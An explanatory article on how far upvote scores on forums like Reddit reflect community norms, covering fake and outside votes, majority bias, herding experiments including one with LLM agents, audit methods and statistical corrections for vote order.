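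Outsiders sometimes arrive in groups to downvote a community's posts, which Reddit users call brigading. One participant in the gun study had posted an anti-gun view in a largely anti-gun subreddit and received many downvotes. The participant said a moderator had blamed bots, or automated accounts. If the moderator was right, the score had little to do with members' opinions. But votes are anonymous, so interviewees can only guess who cast them, and it is tempting to blame outsiders for an unpopular post.

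When turnout is low, a few outside votes can reverse a result. If 5% of each group votes in the 600/400 example, the comment that only A likes gets 30 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Eleven downvotes from outsiders would turn its score from +10 to −1, even though the forum has 1,000 members.

Automated voting is common enough that platforms have to remove it continuously. According to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), Reddit says it cancels nearly 2 million votes a day that it considers inauthentic. This figure includes only the votes Reddit catches. To work out how far the remaining scores are wrong, we would also need the total number of votes and an estimate of how many fake ones get through.

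Digg, a link-sharing site relaunched by its founder Kevin Rose and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, had more trouble and shut down in March 2026, two months after opening to the public. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes a letter from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". He argued that a site that can't trust its votes and comments has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on". Spammers had noticed within hours that links on Digg could help a website's position in Google's results. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside companies' tools to find more, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough.

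In statements quoted by Daily Dot, Digg admitted that, besides its problem with fake votes, it had not found the right "product-market fit", meaning that it had yet to build something enough people wanted. In the letter as quoted, Mezzell did not estimate what share of the votes was fake. The admission about fake votes is still striking, because Digg could see far more about its voters than any outside researcher can, and had planned from the start to verify that they were real.

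Fake votes and organised outside votes don't belong in a count of members' opinions, so the remedy is to remove them. Majority bias needs a different remedy because the 600 votes from group A are genuine. Removing some of them would be unfair to the people who cast them, and keeping them all still gives A every top place.

### In defence of the majority

Many communities would see nothing wrong with that outcome. Majority rule gives every voter the same weight, and the comment that only group A likes has 600 supporters, 50 more than the comment with support in both groups. People also join communities to be with others who share their tastes. Members of r/progun, for example, don't have to give half of their front page to people who want stricter gun laws and have subreddits of their own.

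Some minority views are unwelcome for good reason. A member of r/unpopularopinion defended downvoting there using the example of someone who proposes murdering children for fun. Downvotes can also work as a mild form of reporting, according to the gun study, since they help moderators find spam and hate speech. If group B's shared preference is for insults, fairness does not require giving the group 40% of the top places.

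The defence is weaker when the same people lose every time. In a cookery forum, someone outvoted about garlic may be in the majority about cast-iron pans, so over a year most members will see plenty they like. In the 600/400 example, the same 400 people lose every vote, however reasonable their comments are. They could start another forum, but that helps little if this one is for residents of a small town or people with a rare illness.

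Whether majority approval is the right measure also depends on how it is used. It suits decisions where only one option can win, such as which banner to put at the top of the page, if everyone affected had a fair chance to vote. It also suits the modest claim that most voters liked a comment. It is a bad measure of what a whole community accepts, because 40% of the forum may disagree, and it can't show whether people in the minority feel welcome.

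The score also isn't a good measure of accuracy. In earlier research cited by Efstratiou, moderators of r/AskHistorians said that visitors mostly upvote answers that look attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate answers get fewer votes. Most of those voters may sincerely prefer the attractive answer, even when it is less accurate.

### Checks to run

Platforms can see individual votes, so they can run most of these checks directly. Moderators and outside researchers usually need to survey members or find a substitute in public data.

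1. Measure turnout. Divide the number of people who voted on an item by the number who saw it, and find out what share of the votes came from the most active tenth of voters. If a few dozen people cast half of the votes, the score mainly describes them.
2. Compare turnout between groups. If 30 of A's 600 members and 40 of B's 400 members vote, count each vote from A as 20 and each vote from B as 10, so that the totals match the membership. The comment that only A likes then goes from −10 back to +200. This assumes that voters resemble the non-voters in their own group, and it leaves majority bias exactly where it was.
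3. Report approval separately for each group. "100% of A and 0% of B" and "60% of both" produce the same score, but only the second suggests a shared norm. Define the groups by something other than the votes in question, such as how long people have been members. Groups sorted by how they voted on a comment will always appear to disagree about it.
4. See whether the same people keep losing. Take the members who were outvoted on one set of items and check how often they were outvoted on another.
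5. Recount without outsiders, using only accounts that had taken part in the community before the item appeared. Anyone who can't see individual votes can compare an item's score before and after it reached r/all, though some of the difference may come from members who voted late.
6. Collect the score again later. The platform may have cancelled fake votes in the meantime, and a large drop is a reason to leave the item out.

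Researchers who have only public data can compare the scores that different kinds of author receive, as the r/changemyview study did. A survey is more direct. In the 600/400 example, a random sample of 100 members would include about 60 people from A and 40 from B, enough to show that one group wants the +200 comment on the forum and the other doesn't.

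## Checking how far early votes made the score

Members of the 600/400 forum voted without seeing any scores, but on most sites people do see them. If the first few voters happened to like a comment and others followed, a researcher may mistake a lucky start for a norm. In theory, this effect could be enormous, but experiments have mostly found a smaller one, and its size depends on how the site works.

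### How two votes can settle a score

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an extreme form of herding called an informational cascade, in which people who have seen what others did are better off copying them than acting on their own information.

To apply the idea to a forum, suppose that a post is equally likely to fit the forum's norms or not. Each member reads the post and forms an impression that is right 60% of the time. Members then vote for whichever answer seems more likely.

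If 101 members vote without seeing each other's votes, and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average. The standard deviation is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer members are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that members vote one after another and can see all earlier votes. The first voter has only their own impression to go on. The second voter can tell from the first vote what the first voter thought. If the second voter agrees, they vote the same way. If not, the two impressions cancel out, and the second voter tosses a coin. When the post does fit the norms, the first two votes can turn out like this:

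| First two votes | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two upvotes | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ | 48% |
| Two downvotes | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ | 28% |
| One of each | 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ | 24% |

Suppose the third voter sees two upvotes but has a bad impression of the post. The probability of two upvotes followed by a bad impression is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 if the post fits the norms, and 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 if it doesn't. The post therefore still has a 53% chance of fitting, so the third voter upvotes it despite their own impression. The fourth voter knows that the third would have upvoted either way, so they learn nothing from that vote and are in the same position. They too upvote whatever their own impression, as does everyone after them.

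Two downvotes start a cascade in the other direction. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third voter is in the same position as the first. After ten votes, fewer than one post in a thousand is still undecided. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%, however many people vote. The majority of three people voting in secret would be right slightly more often, 64.8% of the time.

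The scores are misleading too. If 101 independent voters split 61 to 40, the score is only +21, but the odds that the post fits are about 5,000 to 1, because each upvote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each downvote divides them by the same amount. A cascade that starts with the first two votes produces a unanimous +101, but the odds that the post fits are only 12 to 7.

The 63% figure assumes that voters who are torn toss a coin. If they trust their own impression instead, the crowd is right about 69% of the time. Cascades are also fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. For example, a reader whose impressions are right 80% of the time would trust their own bad impression over two upvotes or two hundred.

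Unlike the voters in the model, real voters can decline to vote, as most visitors do. They usually see a total instead of the order of the votes, and few of them calculate odds. The model also assumes that voters are trying to find a right answer and that other people's votes help them do so. That may be true of a newcomer who isn't sure whether jokes are allowed, but someone who knows they dislike a joke has no reason to change their mind just because others like it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people follow earlier votes in practice.

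### Eight versions of the same music chart

A forum has only one history, so nobody can see what its scores would have been if the first voters had been different people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several histories side by side. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, were invited to a site with 48 songs by unknown bands. They chose songs to play, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them.

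The site randomly assigned each person to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds". People in a world could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group to measure how much people liked it when they couldn't see what others had downloaded.

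They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in a different random order for each person, so popular songs didn't get better positions. The second version listed songs in the eight worlds from most to least downloaded, much as a forum page ranks posts by votes.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs becoming more popular and unpopular ones less so. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits, by more than chance differences between independent listeners could explain. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

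Within any one world, the download counts would have seemed to show a clear shared taste. Someone who studied only that world could have explained afterwards why its hits deserved their popularity, much as GPT-4o did for popular Reddit comments.

The random grid gives better evidence of herding than the ranked list, which adds position bias. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from this experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* and reported that people strongly tended to choose songs in certain positions. Some of the extra inequality with the ranked list therefore probably came from the songs' positions rather than the download counts.

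The reanalysis also shows that later listeners corrected some early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent group's ranking. The later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds across the two versions. The average correlation with it rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the grid version and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the ranked-list version. In the cascade model, later voters ignore their own impressions, so they can't correct early mistakes. These listeners heard a song before deciding whether to download it, and many evidently still went by what they heard.

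### What one random vote does

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested herding in votes on comments rather than in song downloads. They used a working discussion site similar to Reddit, but could not name it for legal reasons. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave some new comments an upvote, some a downvote and others no vote. Because they chose the comments at random, any later difference in scores had to come from that first vote, not the comments' quality.

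The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it. If, say, 5% of viewers normally upvote a comment, that would raise the share to 6.6%. The advantage grew as more people voted, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average.

A downvote had no such lasting effect. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people followed the downvote while others corrected it with an upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out. A score can therefore look as if nobody influenced it even when an early vote swayed people in both directions.

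The random vote could have raised scores by changing people's opinions or by attracting different voters. The researchers followed the same users over time and found that both upvotes and downvotes drew attention to a comment and led more people to vote on it. They found little evidence that either attracted a different type of voter. But the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change in how people judged the comments.

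Herding also varied by topic, appearing in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The experiment doesn't explain why, so moderators can't assume that the 25% applies to their own forum.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program picked a new post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A second program did the same with new comments on posts that were rising in popularity. Both programs voted after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

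| | Muchnik and colleagues | Glenski and Weninger, posts | Glenski and Weninger, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Site's ranking | By time | By score | By score |
| One upvote | +25% | +11.02% | No clear gain |
| One downvote | No lasting effect | −5.15% | −37.4% |

The text of the Reddit paper gives the number of comments as 128,316, but the counts for its three groups add up to 96,486.

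On Reddit, a single downvote reduced the average final score of comments by more than a third, and comments that received one were 46.6% less likely to reach a score of 2,000. For posts, the average loss was much smaller, and a downvote didn't reduce the chance of a very high score. It still affected ordinary posts, most of which get hardly any votes. In Glenski and colleagues' earlier report on the posts, one downvote lowered the median score from 2 to 1, while one upvote left it unchanged.

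### Why the two sites differ

The most likely explanation is ranking. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered comments by time, so a downvoted comment kept its place, and readers who thought the downvote unfair could still see the comment and upvote it. On Reddit, a downvote also pushes an item down the page, where fewer people see it and can upvote it. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that in long threads a single downvote was sometimes enough to hide a comment.

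If so, the Reddit results combine herding with position bias, while the results from the other site come closer to herding alone.

Relationships between members may also have played a part. The unnamed site in the 2013 study let people mark each other as friends, and Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, told MIT News that friends seemed to be stepping in to correct downvotes. Reddit users rarely know each other. Glenski and Weninger looked for pairs who often talked and found that more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the writer had never replied to before. Watts also wondered whether the site in the 2013 study was unusually positive, which would make its members quick to cancel a downvote.

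None of these explanations accounts for everything. Reddit's ranking should also have helped upvoted comments, but they gained little on average. Many of them may already have been prominent, since the program chose comments on posts that were attracting attention. Glenski and Weninger didn't record each comment's position, so they couldn't check.

For comments, the effect of a vote faded if the program waited half an hour or more to cast it. For posts, a vote cast after an hour had nearly as much effect as an immediate one, although the researchers had expected early votes to matter more. Votes cast an hour after a post appears should apparently still be counted as early.

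The averages also need caution because Reddit scores are extremely uneven. A few very high scores can shift a whole group's average, and some differences became statistically significant only after the researchers removed the top 1% of items. For upvoted comments, the averages showed no significant gain, but tests comparing whole distributions did find a difference. The safest conclusion is that one vote often changes an item's later score, but by an uncertain amount.

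A post given an upvote in the Reddit experiment was 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. If half of all posts received such a vote at random, they would make up about 55% of the posts that reached 2,000, instead of 50%. One random upvote therefore affects which posts reach the top, but most of those posts would have been there anyway. Real posts can get a much bigger early boost, such as upvotes from five friends within a minute, which neither experiment tested.

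### When a community announces its verdict

People who see a vote total don't always move towards it. Researchers can look for this on the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole because the majority's opinion is announced there at a fixed time. Members describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with one of four labels: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, or nobody is. Members are supposed to upvote labels they agree with. After 18 hours, the label whose comments have the most upvotes becomes the official verdict and appears next to the post's title.

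Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, compared the labels people gave before and after the verdict appeared in 4,695 of these threads, which had about 4 million comments. Nearly all the later labels came from new participants, because only about 1% of users returned to give another.

Later commenters disagreed with each other about as much as earlier ones, though they should have agreed more if people followed the majority. But the verdict seemed to affect what people wrote. In a sample of 800 threads, the last 50 comments before the verdict had much the same mix of labels as the 50 before them, while the 50 just after it had a different mix. The researchers also repeated their main analysis with fake verdict times of 6 and 12 hours and found much smaller changes.

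Much of the change came from fewer people giving a label at all. Newcomers who did give one chose the winning label slightly more often than people just before them if the verdict concerned only the poster, and less often if it was that everyone or nobody was at fault. Goglia and colleagues describe the overall pattern as anti-conformity, but "mixed" seems more accurate because people moved slightly towards the majority after the two most common verdicts.

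The study can't measure the full influence of the majority, because people who commented in the first 18 hours could already read other people's labels and may have been following the crowd before the official verdict. The study also compares comments, not votes. A person who agrees with the verdict may just upvote an existing comment, while a person who disagrees has more reason to write one, so later labels could look more independent than later votes are.

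### Votes with reasons attached

An upvote doesn't record why someone cast it. On Wikipedia, editors who vote on whether to make someone an administrator usually explain their vote publicly. Voting lasts about a week, and then a senior editor called a bureaucrat decides whether there is consensus. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analysed 198,275 such votes from 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013.

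The researchers wanted to know how much each vote added to the discussion. "Support, per above" counts as much as a vote that cites five years of useful work, but it gives later readers nothing new. A program scored every explanation for strong sentiment, confidence, specific details and evidence, and subtracted points for phrases that deferred to earlier voters. They then calculated how far each explanation fell short of the score they would expect given its length and the kind of vote it went with.

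Later voters did add less, using more deferential phrases and citing less evidence. This held even when the researchers compared the same person's votes across elections. When the researchers shuffled the order of votes within each election 200 times, no shuffle produced a trend as strong as the real one. But the change was modest. Between the first voter and the last, deferential language rose by about 0.12 standard deviations and use of evidence fell by about 0.08.

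The simplest reading is that late voters gave thinner explanations because someone had already made their point. The amount of text already on the page explained the trend much better than the visible tally did, and once Chen and colleagues accounted for it, a voter's place in the order made practically no difference. Explanations also tended to be thinner when earlier voters had given evidence, but not when they had made deferential remarks. If voters had been copying the majority, explanations should have thinned out most in one-sided elections, but they thinned out more in close ones, so the tally does not seem to be the cause.

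This makes the study weaker evidence of herding than it may first appear. The study shows that people wrote less informative reasons, not that they changed their votes. An editor might write "per above" to save time after checking a candidate's record carefully and agreeing with the previous voter, or might write it without checking anything. Chen and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, and they have not yet had people check the program's scores.

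Administrators elected with many thinly explained votes were about as active as the others, and no more likely to lose their position for misconduct. These records don't measure the quality of their decisions, but they show no sign that deferential voting led to worse choices. This suggests that a group can choose well even if only some of its members check the candidates.

The margin can mislead because eighty supporting votes may reflect only a handful of separate assessments. Late votes from less connected editors were especially likely to repeat what others had said, and the bureaucrats made no visible allowance for this when they decided close elections. Someone who uses votes to study norms should be careful about treating 80 upvotes as 80 independent opinions, even if every voter sincerely agrees.

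### Herding among AI agents

Some voters may be AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to make choices. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the music experiment with 168,480 of them, using 13 models. The agents couldn't listen to music, so they judged 48 newly generated songs by their titles and lyrics. Each agent had a made-up background and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

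For each model, one group of 1,440 agents could not see any recommendations. Sixteen groups of 720 could see how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these groups saw the song titles in random order, and the other half in order of popularity.

All 13 models herded. The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations moved from those of the independent agents. The average distance was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when they appeared in order of popularity. More capable models generally herded less, as did models that reason before answering. With songs in order of popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far.

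The agents were also less likely to recover from a bad start. Later human listeners had usually moved closer to the independent ranking, but later agents moved closer in some groups and further away in others. When songs were listed by popularity, the agents' average change was close to zero, and in all 13 models the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

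The comparison with people is rough. People heard real songs, could sample as many as they liked, and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep. Each group of agents also used a single model, which may make its members more alike than a crowd of different people or different models. Still, every model was compared with its own independent group, so the finding that agents follow visible totals doesn't depend on the human data.

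Anyone who asks AI agents to rate a forum's posts should therefore hide the existing scores and the other agents' ratings from each agent. On sites where automated accounts vote, removing their votes later may not fully correct the score, because people and other agents may already have reacted to those votes.

### Signs of herding in vote timestamps

Someone who knows when each vote arrived can look for signs of herding without running an experiment. If people vote independently and the audience stays the same, upvotes and downvotes should arrive in a random order. Herding tends to group upvotes with upvotes and downvotes with downvotes.

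A run is an unbroken series of the same kind of vote, so "up, up, down, up" has three runs. If a post has 12 upvotes and 8 downvotes, a random order of those votes has 10.6 runs on average, and only about 0.6% of possible orders have five or fewer. Such a post with five runs is therefore suspicious, but among 1,000 of them about six would have five or fewer by chance. A better test is to shuffle the votes on many posts and check whether the real orders have fewer runs overall than the shuffled ones.

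A change of audience can also make votes cluster. If regular members like a post and visitors from r/all later downvote it, a long run of upvotes will be followed by a long run of downvotes, even if nobody looked at the score. Analysts should test members' and visitors' votes separately, or compare only votes from periods when the audience was stable.

The method can't detect a cascade that began with the first vote. For example, 101 upvotes and no downvotes look the same in any order. Reposts can help because each one starts the voting on the same content again. If 60% of voters like a picture and each of two posts gets 100 independent votes, their shares of upvotes will usually be within about 14 percentage points of each other. If the shares are often as far apart as 90% and 30%, chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The cause could be herding, but people may also tire of a picture they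 have seen before, so the reposts need to reach similar audiences.

Times when a site changes what it displays are especially useful. If a site reveals scores after an hour, an analyst can compare the share of upvotes just before and just after. As with the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole, repeating the comparison at times when nothing changed is a useful check. If the same jump appears at 40 minutes, when scores are still hidden, then revealing the scores didn't cause the jump at one hour.

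Page views help separate herding from position bias. Suppose moderators delete the top comment and the one below it moves up. More people now see that comment, though its score hasn't changed. If its views and votes both double and the share of upvotes stays the same, position explains the increase. Herding is more likely if the share of viewers who upvote rises with the displayed score while the comment stays in one place.

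Records of what people opened can provide further evidence. If early voters usually opened an article before voting and later ones mostly didn't, the later votes probably reflect less independent judgment. This is only a hint, because later voters may have read the article elsewhere.

A correlation between early and later votes is, on its own, little evidence of herding, since a good comment will please both early and late readers. Two other tests compare the votes with ratings from people who never saw the score. The first 30 votes may have influenced later ones if they predict those votes better than the independent ratings do, or if later votes don't move any closer to those ratings.

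## Testing the score against independent judgments and correcting it

Finding out whether the final score is wrong requires asking members about the same items without letting them see the votes. Timestamps can't show this, though they can suggest that voters followed one another.

### How to run an audit

Asking people to compare comments in pairs works well for collecting independent judgments, because they differ in what they mean by four stars out of five but can usually say which of two comments they prefer.

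1. List everything members posted in the period, including items nobody voted on, and draw pairs from the list at random.
2. Remove the scores, authors' names and reply counts, and decide by coin toss which item goes on the left.
3. Assign the pairs to members at random. If people pick what to judge, those with the strongest feelings about an item will judge it most.
4. Ask one question that fits the purpose. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which belongs more in this forum?" can have different answers.
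5. Take the majority's choice in each pair and count how often it is the item with the higher score. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

If the higher score wins in a share *p* of all possible pairs, estimating *p* to within a margin of error of *m* at 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² pairs. For a true rate of 68% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 334 pairs. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

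This calculation wrongly treats the majority's choice in each pair as certain. If 60% of all members prefer one item, a random 50 of them will favour the other item about 7% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the figure is about 24%, so even a score that ranked every such pair correctly would appear to be right only 76% of the time. One check is to split each pair's judges into two random halves. If the halves often disagree, many of the score's apparent mistakes are probably in pairs where members are almost evenly divided.

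With 50 judges per pair, 334 pairs take 16,700 judgments, more than most forums can collect. A small forum can instead ask for one judgment on each of about 380 pairs. That gives the share of individual judgments that favour the higher-scoring item, again to within 5 points, but it doesn't show which item the majority prefers in any one pair.

### What GuessTheKarma found

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) ran an audit of this kind as an online game, *GuessTheKarma*. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles, and said which one they preferred and which they thought had scored higher on Reddit. The researchers included the guessing to make the game fun and used the preferences to judge the scores. Players saw the scores only after answering. By March 2017, the game had collected 20,674 judgments from 2,660 people on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

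The majority preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of the pairs (±4.6 points). This rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, although there were few such pairs. The researchers concluded that score differences within the top quarter meant little. This supports comparing very high scores with low ones, as Goyal and colleagues did when they tested kindness, but not treating the top comment as more welcome than the tenth.

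A majority of players favoured the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs, but only 54% of individual judgments did, because players were divided on most pairs. Only one pair in ten scored above 0.40 on the study's measure of agreement, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18. Players were better at guessing which image had won on Reddit, with 60.6% correct, so people can recognise what a site rewards without liking it themselves. An auditor who asks members what others would prefer will therefore get a different result from one who asks about members' own preferences.

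The 68% applies only to pairs with at least one image from the top quarter of its subreddit. The game used only such pairs because test players had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard. More than half of randomly drawn pairs (0.75 × 0.75, or 56%) would have no such image, so the 68% does not apply to random pairs. The margin of error is also slightly too small, because the 400 pairs reused 325 images and were not fully independent.

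Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatch between scores and preferences mainly to social influence and to the way sites rank and display posts. Some of it must also come from close comparisons and from a change of audience, since many players came from a subreddit about web games and judged images up to nine years old. Scores matched preferences less well in the larger of the eight subreddits tested, where ranking probably matters more, but eight subreddits are too few to be sure.

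The researchers also found that active members of a subreddit were no better than people who didn't use Reddit at guessing which image had scored higher, and took this as support for including outsiders. That seems reasonable for photographs of dogs, but an audit of norms still needs regular members.

### A more favourable estimate

Three years earlier, Stoddard (2015), one of the game's designers, had reached a more favorable conclusion about votes without surveying anyone. For *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, he recorded the votes and positions of articles on Hacker News and five subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of people and scores were hidden.

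To estimate this, he modelled the number of votes an article receives in ten minutes as

expected votes = exp(position + quality + *a* × age + *b* × log(score)).

The exponential makes the four influences multiply. If the top position gets four times as many views as position 30, an article that collects 10 votes at position 30 is doing as well as one that collects 40 at the top. The age term accounts for news going stale, and the score term accounts for herding. The computer finds the values that best fit all the observations. The quality term is the part of an article's appeal that the other three terms don't explain.

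Stoddard tested the method on data from the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. The method predicted the songs' relative popularity among the independent listeners very well, using only data from the groups that saw download counts.

The rank correlation between estimated quality and actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.63 on r/pics and 0.54 on r/worldnews. The published version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, calls popularity a "relatively strong reflection" of quality.

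The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. If quality and score together follow a two-variable bell curve, correlations of 0.54 and 0.80 mean that the score ranks the better item higher in about 69% and 80% of pairs. The lower figure is almost the same as the game's 68%.

Where Stoddard's results are better, his measure of quality may be part of the reason. He estimated quality from the same votes that made up the score, and Glenski and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well such a model must fit before its estimates count as people's real preferences. For r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Stoddard dropped the score term for those two subreddits, which left their estimates with no correction for herding.

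Stoddard's data also left out most of the articles that failed. Members submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. He limits his conclusion to articles that got a reasonable amount of attention, and he thinks some good articles probably never did.

### Good links that nobody noticed

A 2013 study by Eric Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Gilbert, who teaches a course on online communities at Georgia Tech, had heard his students complain that links they posted on Reddit failed, then took off when somebody else posted them. Nieman Lab reports that he wanted to find out how often this happens.

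A better title could explain some of the later successes, but most resubmitted links kept more than half the words of the original title. Where an article happens to be placed also matters. Stoddard looked at Hacker News articles that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the main ranking, within half an hour of submission. Whether they landed on the first page depended on which other articles were there at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

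Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, notes that Gilbert studied only r/pics and extends the question to every Reddit post from August 2014. About 52% of them ended without a net upvote. Olson reads this as confirmation of Gilbert's result, but the percentages match only by coincidence. Gilbert's figure is the share of eventual hits that failed at first, while Olson's is the share of all posts that failed, many of which may have deserved to.

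Reddit's general manager at the time, Erik Martin, told Nieman Lab that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Reddit's own records aren't enough to check this, because a remarkable link that failed once and was never reposted looks like any other failure. YouTube views offer a partial check. Stoddard found that, among videos that did well on r/videos in 2012, 59% of those with over a million YouTube views succeeded on their first submission, compared with 76% of the rest. The rate was lower for widely watched videos because people had submitted them more often, giving them more chances to succeed after a failure, and not because they were worse.

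Reposting therefore corrects some of the error for links, but rarely for comments, because people seldom post the same comment twice. A low score is weak evidence when few people saw the item, so an audit should include items without votes. An ignored comment that raters keep preferring in paired comparisons is one of the most useful things an audit can find.

### Is independent judgment the right yardstick?

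Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, object to treating independent votes as the truth because doing so assumes from the start that people don't choose better when they can see each other's choices.

They tested this with two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. Ten people answered questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 upvoted the explanations they thought were good, some with earlier votes visible and some without. Groups of 100 new people then took a test with only the two most upvoted explanations to help them.

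People who got the explanations chosen with visible votes reported learning more than those who got the explanations chosen independently. They also had higher test scores on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Outside professors gave the two sets about the same grades. The visible-vote groups also saw the explanations in order of votes, while the independent group saw them in random order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the counts from that of the order.

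The objection matters when votes are supposed to find the most useful answer, since later voters can rely on an early voter who has read carefully. It matters less for norms, because votes on what members find acceptable should measure the members' own opinions rather than find a correct answer.

### Correcting a score from its history

An audit estimates how often the score is wrong across a forum, but correcting every item would take a very large audit. Some researchers instead try to use the order of the votes to estimate what each item's score should have been.

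Corrections for herding require data on when each vote arrived and where the item stood on the page at the time. Stack Exchange publishes enough data to reconstruct this, but Reddit does not. *CommunityBench* (2026), which uses Reddit votes to test language models, notes that the site's data service gives only a comment's net score. The paper estimates the upvotes and downvotes behind that score, but even exact totals would not show the order in which the votes arrived.

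*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) introduced a correction called the Chinese Voting Process, named after the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which new diners tend to join the fullest tables. In the voting version, a visitor to a question either writes a new answer or picks an existing one, and answers near the top are usually more likely to be picked. The visitor then votes the picked answer up or down, depending partly on its quality and partly on its existing votes.

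The key idea is that a vote against the crowd is more informative than a vote with it. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another gets the same votes in reverse order. Both have a score of 0, but the model rates the first as poor and the second as good, because in each case the fourth voter went against a unanimous majority.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, build on this. In their model, the chance that a vote is an upvote is

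S(*q* + λ*R* + ν*L* + β/(1 + *D*)).

S is a function that turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and −1 becomes 27%. The other terms are:

- *q*, the quality of the answer, which the method is trying to find.
- *R*, the share of earlier votes on the answer that were positive. The weight λ shows how strongly the community follows them.
- *L*, the answer's length relative to the other answers. The weight ν differs by question, since readers sometimes want detail and sometimes don't.
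- *D*, the answer's displayed rank, with 1 at the top. The fraction 1/(1 + *D*) falls from 1/2 at the top to 1/3 in second place and 1/4 in third. The weight β shows how much rank affects votes.

This discounts herding because each vote moves the estimate of *q* in proportion to how unexpected the vote was. For example, if *q* is −1, λ is 2, and length and rank are ignored, the chance of another upvote is 73% when all earlier votes were positive and 50% when they were evenly split. After unanimous approval, an upvote therefore raises the estimate with a weight of 0.27, and a downvote lowers it with a weight of 0.73. After an even split, both weights are 0.5.

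Once it has the weights, the method calculates the "counterfactual" in its name, which is how people would have voted on each answer if it had appeared with a mix of ranks and earlier votes typical of the community.

### Two answers with the same score

Liu and colleagues illustrate the herding correction with two answers that stay in the same position and end with a score of 0. One gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes and has an estimated quality of −0.146. The other gets alternating votes, starting with an upvote, and has an estimated quality of −0.118.

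Both estimates are negative because the method discards the first vote, which no earlier vote could have influenced. That leaves each answer with two upvotes and three downvotes. The remaining difference of 0.028 comes from the order of the votes and changes the predicted chance of an upvote by less than one percentage point. The effect could be larger with a longer voting history.

The researchers discard the first vote on each answer because it has no context for the model to learn from, even though it is the only vote that is certainly free of herding. As a result, an answer with only one vote gets no estimate.

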